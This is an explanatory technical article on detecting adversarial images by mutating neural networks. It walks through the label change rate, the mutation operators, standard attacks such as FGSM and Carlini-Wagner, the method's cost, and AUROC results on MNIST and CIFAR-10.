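# Detecting adversarial inputs by mutating a neural network: how the method works and which attacks it misses

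## Classifiers, adversarial examples and mutation testing

Model mutation testing detects images or other inputs that someone has altered to fool a neural network. It makes many copies of the network, each with a small random change, runs the input through all of them, and flags the input if too many copies disagree with the original network. Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed the method in *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018), which appeared at a software engineering conference in 2019 along with a tool, mMutant. They tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The method combines research on attacks against image classifiers with mutation testing, an old technique that programmers use to check their tests.

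### From scores to a label

A classifier is a network that gives each input one label from a fixed set. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) uses a small one that recognises handwritten digits. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. Layers of artificial neurons process these numbers in turn. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. Training on 60,000 labelled digits set the weights. The final output is ten scores, called logits, one for each digit.

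Suppose that for some image the score is 8 for "7", 5 for "9", 3 for "2" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. The softmax function turns such scores $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here "7" gets a probability of 0.944, "9" gets 0.047, and the rest share under 1%. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is "7". The network's confidence is the probability of that class, 0.944. Its margin is the highest score minus the second-highest score, which is 3.

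Confidence and margin are related but not interchangeable. A margin of $m$ makes the top class $e^m$ times as probable as the runner-up, but confidence also depends on the other eight classes. A margin of 3 can therefore occur with any confidence from about 0.69 to 0.95. Confidence above 0.9 requires a margin of at least 2.2.

Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label switches from one class to another and the margin is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines an input's distance from the boundary as the length of the smallest change that alters its label. For a classifier with two classes and one linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, this distance is $|f(x)| / \lVert w \rVert$, the size of the score divided by how steeply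 the score changes. The same margin can therefore correspond to a large or a small distance, depending on that steepness. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a small network with two inputs that learned the logical AND. Its output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43), which shows that an input can be very close to the boundary and still get a confident answer.

Scores also have no natural scale. Multiplying all ten by 100 changes neither the labels nor the boundary, but it raises confidence to almost 1. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, has a similar effect. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that the absolute values of the scores summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in a distilled one. Comparing raw margins across networks is therefore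 risky.

### What attacks minimise and when they stop

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly altered on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that adversarial changes cause far more errors than random noise of much greater size. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The size of the change is usually measured as the number of pixels changed ($L_0$), the straight-line distance between the original and altered images ($L_2$) or the largest change to any one pixel ($L_\infty$).

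Wang and colleagues use "adversarial" more broadly, for every input that the network gets wrong. This includes untouched test images that the network mislabels, which they report as a separate group. It helps to keep these wrongly labelled inputs apart from inputs that an attacker made.

The attacks below appear throughout the literature on detection. An attack's stopping rule determines how far past the decision boundary its output lands.

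The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does not look for the boundary at all. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, work out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the network's loss, the penalty that training drives down. They then shift every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

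Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights and $y$ the correct label. The attack takes a single step, with its size set by $\epsilon$, and does not minimise anything. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) repeats a smaller version of that step, clipping each time so that no pixel moves more than $\epsilon$ from its original value. It too increases the loss without trying to keep the change small within that limit. Their version runs for a fixed number of steps, 20 when $\epsilon$ is 16 on the usual 0–255 pixel scale, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed range. It continues after the label has changed. *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) instead describes a BIM that stops at the first wrong label,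 so two papers can both report results on "BIM" for inputs at quite different distances past the decision boundary.

The substitute-model attack, often just called "black-box", suits an attacker who cannot see inside the target model. The attacker trains a separate network to imitate the target's answers, then attacks that substitute, relying on the resulting inputs to fool the target too. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) reports success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% against models on Amazon's and Google's services, after 800 queries. Any minimising or stopping rule in the attack applies to the substitute's decision boundary, so it does not control where the resulting input falls relative to the target's boundary. Wang and colleagues used FGSM to attack the substitute.

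DeepFool looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that alters an image's label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest boundary of that linear approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Because this procedure tends to converge on the boundary itself, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increase the total change by 2% to cross it. Their changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's.

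Papernot and colleagues' Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to alter few pixels. It uses derivatives to find the pair of pixels that most raises the target class's score while lowering the others, changes both, and repeats until the target label appears or it reaches a cap on altered pixels. It succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and altered about 4% of the pixels on average. Each step can raise two pixels to full brightness, so the last step may overshoot the decision boundary a little.

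The Carlini-Wagner attack lets the attacker choose the depth. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $t$ is the target class and the $z_i$ are the scores. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's score pulls ahead of its best rival, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. An outer search looks for the smallest weight $c$ that still succeeds. That lead is exactly the margin, so $\kappa = 0$ gives an input just past the boundary and $\kappa = 20$ gives one with a margin of about 20. Carlini and Wagner set $\kappa$ to 0 for their main attacks, and Wang and colleagues write the formula with zero in that place.

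Two further attacks need only the output probabilities. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changes one pixel, found by differential evolution, a search that generates new candidates from the better old ones. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) describes the search as minimising the output for the correct class and ending after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the probability passes a preset level. The attack worked on 68.36% of CIFAR-10 test images, with an average confidence of 73.22%. The local-search attack, which is greedier, perturbs a few pixels, keeps those that lower the correct class's probability most, and tries their neighbours next. It stops at the first wrong label or after a set number of rounds.

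The size of the change to an image does not determine how far into the wrong class the image lands. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, their attack needed an average $L_2$ change of 0.17 to reach the easiest wrong class and DeepFool needed 0.85, yet both attacks stop just after crossing the decision boundary. Where the wrong class's score climbs steeply, a slightly larger change can produce a much larger margin.

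### Robustness, detection and what the attacker knows

One defense against adversarial examples is to make the classifier robust, so that it labels the altered image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training, which mixes newly generated adversarial examples into the training data. This cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the classifier's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%.

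Detection methods screen inputs at run time and leave the classifier unchanged. The detector only has to separate suspicious inputs from normal ones, not find their correct labels. The system can then reject the suspicious inputs or pass them to a person. Model mutation testing is a detection method. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, think a detector can be useful even alongside a robust classifier, because when the robust and ordinary networks disagree, it helps to know whether an attack is the cause.

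How well a detector performs depends on what the attacker knows about it, which is separate from what the attacker knows about the classifier. An attacker running DeepFool, for example, needs full access to the classifier but may not know the detector exists. Aldahdooh and colleagues call an attacker who is unaware of the detector a zero-knowledge adversary. Wang and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker in their main experiments, where they ran standard attacks against the original network and then checked how many of the resulting inputs the detector caught.

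A better-placed attacker can submit inputs and see the network's outputs, but not its internals. Papernot and colleagues call this using the network as an "oracle". If there is a detector, the attacker also learns whether the system accepted each input. Aldahdooh and colleagues define the intermediate attacker differently, as one who knows the type of detector in use but not its details. The strongest attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their settings, and can design an attack to beat both. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack.

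### Mutation testing, and how the detector reverses it

Mutation testing checks whether a set of tests would catch bugs by planting bugs in the program. *DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small fault, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. It then runs each mutant on the tests that the original program passes. A mutant is "killed" if any test gives a different result, and "survives" otherwise. The mutation score is the number of killed mutants divided by the total number of mutants.

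Suppose a function adds postage to a price. With a price of 20 and postage of 0, it returns 20 whether it adds or subtracts, so a test with those values can't detect a mutant that subtracts. The mutant survives, and the programmer learns that the suite needs a test with nonzero postage.

Ma and colleagues adapted mutation testing to neural networks, with rules for altering the training data, the training program or the trained network. The purpose was still to grade the test data. They note that test data scores higher when its inputs lie near the decision boundary. A mutant's boundary is in a slightly different place, so inputs close to the original boundary are the most likely to be classified differently.

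Wang and colleagues use mutants to detect adversarial inputs rather than to evaluate tests. In *DeepMutation*, an input that many mutants mislabel is a good test. In model mutation testing, the share of mutants that relabel an input is called its label change rate, and a high rate is evidence that the input is adversarial. Ma and colleagues use only test inputs that the original network labels correctly, so their method requires the correct labels. These are not available at run time, so the detector compares each mutant's label with the original network's label, whether or not that label is correct.

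### Measuring a detector: ROC curves and AUROC

A detector flags an input as adversarial if its label change rate is above a threshold. Suppose four normal inputs have rates of 0%, 1%, 2% and 10%, and four adversarial inputs have rates of 5%, 20%, 30% and 50%. With a threshold of 2%, the detector catches all four adversarial inputs but also flags one of the normal ones. Raising the threshold to 10% removes that false alarm, but the detector then misses the adversarial input with a rate of 5%.

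A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every possible threshold. One axis is the share of adversarial inputs caught, and the other is the false alarm rate, which is the share of normal inputs flagged. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one. The example has 16 such pairs, and the adversarial input has the higher rate in 15 of them, so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

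AUROC is useful for comparing detectors because it doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. A detector in use runs at one threshold, however, and a detector with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the low false alarm rates that a busy system needs. AUROC is also unaffected by how rare attacks are. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 normal images against up to 1,000 from each attack. Suppose instead that one input in a thousand is adversarial, and that a detector catches 95% of those with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 adversarial ones and 4,995 normal ones, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

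## How mutants of a network are made

A mutation operator is a rule for turning a network into a mutant. Ma and colleagues defined sixteen. Eight are source-level operators, which change the training data or the training program and then train a new network. Five of these change the data, for example by deleting or mislabeling some images. Three change the program by removing a layer, adding one, or leaving out a layer's activation function, which is the function each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. The other eight are model-level operators, which edit a trained network without retraining it.

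Retraining is too slow for a detector that needs dozens or hundreds of mutants, so Wang and colleagues considered only the model-level operators and used four of them. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a comparison on LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network, in which mutation analysis took less than 49 minutes with edited copies and more than 123 hours with retrained ones.

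| Model-level operator | What it does | Used in the 2019 detector |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Fuzzing | Replaces some weights with random values | Yes |
| Weight Shuffling | Reorders a neuron's incoming weights | Yes |
| Neuron Switch | Swaps neurons within a layer | Yes |
| Neuron Activation Inverse | Flips the sign of a neuron's sum | Yes |
| Neuron Effect Blocking | Sets a neuron's outgoing weights to zero | No |
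| Layer Deactivation | Cancels the effect of a whole layer | No |
| Layer Addition | Inserts an extra layer | No |
| Activation Function Removal | Removes a layer's activation function | No |

Wang and colleagues say only that they left out the other four operators because these do not suit the architecture of the networks in the study. That is plausible for Layer Deactivation and Layer Addition, which need a layer whose input and output have the same shape, because none of LeNet's weighted layers meets that condition. It is less plausible for Neuron Effect Blocking, which only sets weights to zero. Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026) used that operator on LeNet-5 in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*. They avoided the layer-level operators because these tend to produce trivial mutants, which are so badly damaged that almost any test exposes them.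 That reason would also apply to the detector.

### The four operators on a toy layer

In this example, a layer of three neurons receives the inputs (1, 2, 3). Its activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the neurons have no bias, the constant that a neuron usually adds to its sum.

| Neuron | Weights | Sum | Output |
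|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 1, −2 | −3 | 0 |
| C | 0, 2, −1 | 1 | 1 |

The layer passes (3, 0, 1) on to the next one.

Gaussian Fuzzing replaces individual weights with random draws from a bell curve. In Wang and colleagues' version, the curve has the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in that layer, here 0.33 and 1.33. Suppose the operator picks A's first weight, 2, and draws 0.5. A's sum falls to 1.5 and the layer's output becomes (1.5, 0, 1). Ma and colleagues instead centre the curve on the old weight and let the user choose its width. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the new weight would almost always fall between 1.7 and 2.3, and A's output between 2.7 and 3.3. Wang and colleagues' version is therefore rougher, especially on unusually large weights, which it tends to replace with ones of typical size.

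Weight Shuffling picks a neuron and reorders its incoming weights, so the same weights apply to different inputs. For neuron A, the order 1, 2, −1 gives a sum of 2, and the order −1, 1, 2 gives 7.

Neuron Switch exchanges the incoming weights of neurons in the same layer. Swapping A and B changes the output to (0, 3, 1). The layer still computes the same three numbers, but the next layer now applies B's outgoing weights to A's number and A's outgoing weights to B's. If the outgoing weights moved along with the neurons, the network would behave exactly as before.

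Neuron Activation Inverse multiplies a neuron's weights by −1. A's sum becomes −3, so its output drops to 0. B's sum becomes 3, so it starts to produce output. Ma and colleagues describe the operator as flipping the sign of the sum itself, which is equivalent when there is no bias.

Gaussian Fuzzing can produce weights outside the network's original range, while shuffling and switching only rearrange existing weights. *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (2025) reports that applying Gaussian Fuzzing many times to the same network can enlarge the weights until the outputs are no longer valid numbers. The detector avoids this build-up because it makes every mutant directly from the original network.

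### The mutation rate

The mutation rate is the share of neurons or weights that an operator changes. Wang and colleagues used rates of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 for their MNIST network, a LeNet with 236 neurons. For CIFAR-10 they used lower rates of 0.003, 0.005 and 0.007 on GoogLeNet, which has 7,914 neurons. In both networks, a convolutional filter, a small set of weights that the network slides across the image, counts as one neuron. At these rates, Weight Shuffling and Neuron Activation Inverse change 3, 8 or 12 neurons in LeNet and 24, 40 or 56 in GoogLeNet, rounded up.

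The same rate means something different for the other two operators. Gaussian Fuzzing applies it to individual weights. Ma and colleagues' LeNet has 107,786 trainable parameters, so a rate of 0.01 would redraw 1,078 of them across the network.

Neuron Switch applies the rate to each layer separately, so it can swap neurons only in layers where the rate selects at least two. LeNet's layers have 6, 16, 120, 84 and 10 neurons. At a rate of 0.01, only the layer of 120 is large enough, and the mutant differs from the original by a single swap. At 0.003, a layer needs more than 333 neurons. This is probably why Wang and colleagues could not make any Neuron Switch mutants of GoogLeNet at that rate. It may also help explain why Neuron Switch detected attacks less well than the other operators.

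### The 90% accuracy filter

The same mutation rate can change behaviour much more in one mutant than in another. Ma and colleagues used a rate of 1% for weights and neurons in three networks. Their model-level mutants made errors on 1.55% of images for one MNIST network and 11.48% for the CIFAR-10 network, measured on a balanced sample of test images that the original networks had labelled correctly. Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, point out that neurons differ in importance, so changing one can have a much larger effect than changing another. They conclude that the field lacks a clear sense of what a small mutant is.

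Wang and colleagues count a change as small only if the mutant keeps at least 90% of the original network's accuracy on the test set. The original MNIST network's accuracy was 98.3%, so its mutants needed at least 88.5%. For CIFAR-10, the original accuracy was 90.5% and the minimum was 81.5%. They discarded the rest and kept generating mutants until they had 500 for each operator and rate.

This filter limits how often normal inputs can change label. A mutant that passes can mislabel at most a tenth of the images that the original network labels correctly, plus one more for each of the original's mistakes that it fixes. On MNIST, that is at most 11.7% of normal test images. The average label change rate of those images can't exceed 11.7% either, because averaging over images and averaging over mutants give the same number. The measured averages on MNIST were below 4%. The filter doesn't limit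 the rates of adversarial examples, because the test set contains none, so their rates can be higher than those of normal inputs, as the detector requires.

This procedure has two weaknesses. The filter uses average accuracy, so a mutant could pass while mislabelling nearly every image of one digit. Wang and colleagues also took their 1,000 normal images from the test set they used to select mutants. Normal images from elsewhere might change label slightly more often, but selecting mutants on 10,000 images at once should not distort the result much.

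The filter also limits how much mutants can differ from one another. If two mutants each label about a tenth of normal images differently from the original network, they must agree with each other on at least about four-fifths of those images. An input whose label would change only if the decision boundary moved a long way is likely to keep its label in nearly every mutant. Pruned or separately trained networks, which some later detectors use, can differ more.

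Raising the mutation rate doesn't avoid this problem. Ghanbari and colleagues used Ma and colleagues' looser filter, which by default rejects a mutant if it mislabels more than 20% of the test inputs that the original network gets right. At rates above 5%, the generator ran for days without producing an acceptable mutant. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), which uses model-level mutants to rank adversarial inputs, also looks for a suitable mutation rate first, so that the mutants don't behave too differently from the original network.

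### The cost of making and running mutants

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, finding one valid mutant took from 1.4 seconds (Gaussian Fuzzing on MNIST) to 16.1 seconds (Neuron Activation Inverse on CIFAR-10). Running an image through a network took 0.3 to 0.7 milliseconds. They note that making an arbitrary mutant is much quicker than a valid one, so most of the time presumably goes into checking candidates against the test set and discarding those that fail.

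Let $c_g$ be the time needed to find a valid mutant, $c_f$ the time needed to run one, and $n$ the number of mutants that the detector needs to reach a verdict. Making new mutants for every image costs $n(c_g + c_f)$ per image. With Neuron Activation Inverse on CIFAR-10, $n$ averaged 69, which gives about 18.5 minutes for one image. If the detector stores its mutants and uses them again, the cost for $m$ images is

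$$C(m) = m \cdot n \cdot c_f + n \cdot c_g$$

The time in the second term is now spent only once, and each image takes about 21 milliseconds. Some images need more than the average number of mutants, so the stored pool has to be larger than 69. Making 500, as Wang and colleagues did, would take a little over two hours.

A detector with stored mutants can reportedly check an image within 0.1 seconds. The measured timings support this except for Neuron Switch on CIFAR-10, where an average of 284 mutants at 0.5 milliseconds each would take 0.14 seconds. Even in the faster case, the detector does about 70 times as much computation as the classifier alone. This is practical for a network that runs in a third of a millisecond. It could be too slow for a much larger network, although the mutants can run in parallel.

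### Faster mutation testing in 2025 and 2026

Most work on speeding up mutation testing is about grading test sets, where every mutant has to process thousands of inputs. In *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, Lyons and Ghanbari (2025) tried two ways to speed it up on eight small networks.

Neuron clustering groups the neurons in a layer that have similar weights and changes each group together, which produces fewer mutants. It cut testing time by 69.77% on average but raised mutation scores by about 27%. Changing a whole group amounts to using a higher mutation rate, and the inflated scores came from inputs that the original network labelled correctly. The time saved would not be worthwhile for a detector, because normal inputs would probably change label more often and cause more false alarms.

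Mutant clustering makes all the mutants, groups those with similar changes in similar places, and tests one from each group. It reduced the time taken by 35.31%, with an average error of 1.96% in the mutation score, though errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out in that average. A detector could use clustering to remove near-duplicates from its stored pool. The benefit is uncertain because Lyons and Ghanbari changed one neuron per mutant, whereas the detector's mutants have changes scattered over several layers. The detector also stops once it has enough evidence, so it already avoids testing every mutant. Lyons and Ghanbari mention adversarial detection as a possible application but measured only the effect on grading test sets.

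*MuFF* (2025) describes a faster way to make mutants. Its operators weaken weights or neurons by finely controlled amounts, and it uses binary search to find mutants that can be distinguished from the original on a test set. It is 61 times as fast as DeepCrime, a tool that retrains every mutant. The detector already avoids retraining, so it would not gain the same speedup, but a similar search might find mutants that pass the accuracy filter with fewer failed attempts.

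Mure, a method by Ghanbari and colleagues, is a better fit for detection. It uses memoization, which means storing a result to reuse later. If a mutant's first change is in the fourth layer, its first three layers compute the same thing as the original network's. Mure runs the original once, stores the output of the third layer and starts the mutant from there. This provably gives the same results as running every mutant in full. Across seven networks, it cut the time needed by 44.54% on average, with savings from 16% for a network that classifies news articles to 76% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

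The saving shrinks as the mutation rate rises, because changes are more likely to hit an early layer. In LeNet, for example, the two convolutional layers contain 22 of the 236 neurons. Three randomly chosen changes leave both layers intact about 74% of the time, but 12 changes do so only about 30% of the time. Ghanbari and colleagues still measured savings of more than 20% at a rate of 5%.

A run-time detector could use memoization because it already has to run each image through the original network to get a label, which produces the intermediate results. Memoization would also help with the accuracy filter, since the filter runs every candidate on the same test images. Ghanbari and colleagues name Wang and colleagues' detector as a possible use, but their timings are for grading test sets. They also warn that rounding errors on graphics processors could make the results differ slightly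 from those of a full run.

### Whether mutants need to resemble real faults

Panichella and Liem object that some model-level operators are unlikely to produce realistic faults. A training procedure updates weights by strict and consistent rules, and would not duplicate a layer or change an activation function.

Later experiments support the objection. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) took real bugs from four public collections and compared the test inputs that exposed each bug with those that exposed mutants of the corrected network. Retrained mutants matched the real bugs significantly better than edited ones.

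In 2026 Ahmed and colleagues tried to get that realism without retraining. Their tool, TensorMutation, predicts how a given training fault would change a network's weights and applies the change directly. On 12 programs with real faults, its mutants resembled the faults significantly more than did mutants from DeepMutation++, a successor to Ma and colleagues' tool. But TensorMutation's mutants were not significantly more realistic than mutants made with random changes of the same size. That could mean the size of a change matters more than its direction, but 12 programs are too few to tell.

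Realism matters a lot when mutants are used to judge a test suite, because each mutant stands in for a bug that someone might introduce. A suite that catches only unrealistic mutants might miss the bugs that occur in practice. Ma and colleagues say they did not design their operators to simulate human mistakes.

Mutations are good enough for a detector if they change the labels of adversarial inputs much more often than those of normal inputs, even if no training run could have produced the mutated networks. Researchers can measure this by running both kinds of input through the mutants. The result may depend on the attack, because mutants that relabel images just past the decision boundary may not relabel images further inside the wrong class.

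## The label change rate and what it showed for each attack

The label change rate (LCR) is the score on which model mutation testing bases its verdict. If $f$ is the original network and $F$ is a set of mutants, the LCR of an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{LCR}(x) = \frac{|\{f_i \in F : f_i(x) \neq f(x)\}|}{|F|}$$

where the vertical bars count the members of a set. If 27 out of 100 mutants disagree with the original network's label, the LCR is 27/100, or 27%.

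The LCR doesn't depend on which other labels those 27 mutants give. If the original network labels a digit "7", the LCR is the same whether all 27 mutants label it "9" or 20 label it "9" and the other 7 label it "2". The LCR doesn't depend on the scores behind the labels either, so a mutant that scores "7" only slightly above "9" counts as fully agreeing with the original.

The label change rate (LCR) is an estimate because the mutants are a random sample of those the operator could produce. For an LCR of 27%, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points with 100 mutants and 2.0 with 500. LCRs are comparable only between inputs tested on mutants made with the same operator and mutation rate. On MNIST, normal images had an average LCR of 0.12% with Neuron Switch at a mutation rate of 0.01 and 3.88% with Neuron Activation Inverse at 0.05.

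### nMutant, which changes the input instead

Four of the five people behind model mutation testing had tried a related idea earlier in 2018. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing*, described nMutant, a detector that leaves the network alone and makes many slightly altered copies of the input. Its score has the same form as the LCR:

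$$\kappa(x) = \frac{|\{x_m \in X_m(x) : f(x_m) \neq f(x)\}|}{|X_m(x)|}$$

Here $X_m(x)$ is the set of altered copies. The changes are random but meant to be realistic, such as different lighting or a rectangle covering part of the picture.

The experiment used 1,000 altered copies of each image. With the smallest changes, the label switched for 0.13% of the copies of normal MNIST images, compared with 4.86% for FGSM images and 10.41% for Carlini-Wagner images. The rate separated normal from attacked images less well on CIFAR-10, where the averages for attacked images ranged from 54% to 69%, but the confidence interval for the normal average reached 24.18%.

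nMutant moves the input while the decision boundary stays where it is. Model mutation testing moves the boundary while the input stays where it is. This has some practical consequences. nMutant needs only the network's labels, so it works on a network whose weights are secret, whereas making mutants requires the weights. On the other hand, nMutant has to generate new copies for every input, and someone has to decide which changes are harmless for each kind of data. A change in lighting makes sense for a photograph but not for a computer program that might be malware. Mutants are reusable, and the 90% accuracy filter gives a single check on whether the changes were small enough.

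### The 2019 experiment

Wang and colleagues measured the label change rate (LCR) with their pools of 500 LeNet and GoogLeNet mutants. They used 1,000 images per attack on each dataset, except for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, which produced only 743. The wrongly labelled groups had 171 images for MNIST and 951 for CIFAR-10, nearly all the mistakes the two networks make on the 10,000 test images in each dataset.

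The table gives the average LCR in per cent with Neuron Activation Inverse, at the lowest and highest mutation rates for each network.

| Inputs | MNIST, 0.01 | MNIST, 0.05 | CIFAR-10, 0.003 | CIFAR-10, 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.28 | 3.88 | 2.20 | 7.28 |
| JSMA | 50.80 | 59.07 | 28.65 | 56.02 |
| DeepFool | 37.62 | 50.30 | 30.84 | 54.41 |
| FGSM | 47.56 | 54.54 | 14.06 | 36.19 |
| Black-box | 44.94 | 53.97 | 10.36 | 27.57 |
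| Carlini-Wagner | 12.07 | 27.73 | 19.77 | 41.22 |
| Wrongly labelled | 14.58 | 32.53 | 17.95 | 39.76 |

Images from every attack had a higher average label change rate than normal images, and this was also true for the other three operators at every mutation rate. The gap varied a lot. At a mutation rate of 0.05 on MNIST, the average for JSMA was 15 times that of normal images, and the average for Carlini-Wagner was 7 times.

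The label change rate seems to vary much more among FGSM images than among Carlini-Wagner images. Wang and colleagues give a 99% confidence interval for each average, and if they computed it in the usual way, the standard deviation across inputs can be calculated from its width. On MNIST, at a mutation rate of 0.01, it is about 44 percentage points for FGSM and 13 for Carlini-Wagner. The FGSM average is 48%, so the standard deviation could be at most about 50 points, and only if every image had a rate of either 0% or 100%. The FGSM images must therefore fall mostly into two groups, one that changes label in almost every mutant and one that changes in hardly any. Most Carlini-Wagner images have fairly low rates. This fits the design of the attacks, since FGSM takes a step of fixed size regardless of how far away the decision boundary is.

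### Choosing a mutation rate

A higher mutation rate makes both adversarial and normal inputs change label more often. On CIFAR-10, raising the mutation rate from 0.003 to 0.007 increased the average label change rate from 14.06% to 36.19% for FGSM inputs and from 2.20% to 7.28% for normal images. The gap between them grew from 12 to 29 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 6.4 to 5.0.

Wang and colleagues use the ratio as their measure of distance and report values of up to 375. The largest come from Neuron Switch at a mutation rate of 0.01 on MNIST, where the label change rate averaged 44.67% for FGSM images and 0.12% for normal images. Yet Neuron Switch was the worst of the four operators at separating FGSM images from normal ones. The ratio can be huge because normal images almost never change label, but that doesn't help detect an adversarial image that almost never changes either.

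A low rate also means that a detector needs more mutants to gather evidence. With Neuron Switch at 0.005 on CIFAR-10, DeepFool images had an average LCR of only 0.86%, even though this was 43 times the average for normal images. At that LCR, a detector would have to run more than a hundred mutants, on average, to get one label change.

On MNIST, raising the mutation rate mattered most for inputs with low label change rates. Going from 0.01 to 0.05 more than doubled the average label change rate for Carlini-Wagner and wrongly labelled images, but raised FGSM's only from 47.56% to 54.54%. Wang and colleagues chose mutation rates of 0.05 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10 for their detector as a reasonable balance.

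Wu, Michel and Briot (2019), in *Leveraging Model Interpretability and Stability to increase Model Robustness*, looked for the best mutation rate more systematically. They used InceptionV3, a larger image classifier, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. They compared images that the network labelled correctly with images that it got wrong, without any attack. With Neuron Activation Inverse at a rate of 0.2%, the average LCR was 7.1% for correct labels and 41.5% for wrong ones. One standard deviation below the higher average was 18.5%, and one above the lower average was 21.1%, so the two groups overlapped even within one standard deviation. The overlap was smallest at 0.2% and larger at 0.15% and 0.25%, so past some point a higher rate stops helping.

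### AUROC against two baselines

AUROC accounts for this overlap because it compares how individual inputs rank. Wang and colleagues compared the LCR with two earlier detectors, nMutant and one from *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017). The second detector combines two measurements. It estimates how close an input is to the training images of its predicted class, as represented in the network's last hidden layer. It also runs the network 50 times with random neurons switched off and measures how much the output varies, which is similar to mutation testing.

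In the table, NAI stands for Neuron Activation Inverse, GF for Gaussian Fuzzing, WS for Weight Shuffling and NS for Neuron Switch. A dash means there is no baseline figure.

| Inputs | Feinman and colleagues | nMutant | NAI | GF | WS | NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | | |
| JSMA | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
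| Black-box | – | 0.940 | 0.979 | 0.976 | 0.973 | 0.963 |
| FGSM | 0.906 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.979 | 0.939 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.923 | 0.909 |
| Wrongly labelled | – | 0.970 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.969 | 0.961 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| JSMA | 0.915 | 0.875 | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.973 | 0.936 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.974 | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.899 | 0.846 |
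| FGSM | 0.722 | 0.910 | 0.896 | 0.878 | 0.846 | 0.756 |
| Black-box | – | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.837 | 0.870 | 0.707 |
| Wrongly labelled | – | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.833 |

Ten of these groups have a baseline figure, and the LCR with its best operator scored highest in six of them. nMutant scored highest on FGSM images for both datasets, though by a negligible 0.002 on MNIST, and on black-box images for CIFAR-10, by a substantial 0.051. Feinman and colleagues' detector scored highest on Carlini-Wagner images for MNIST.

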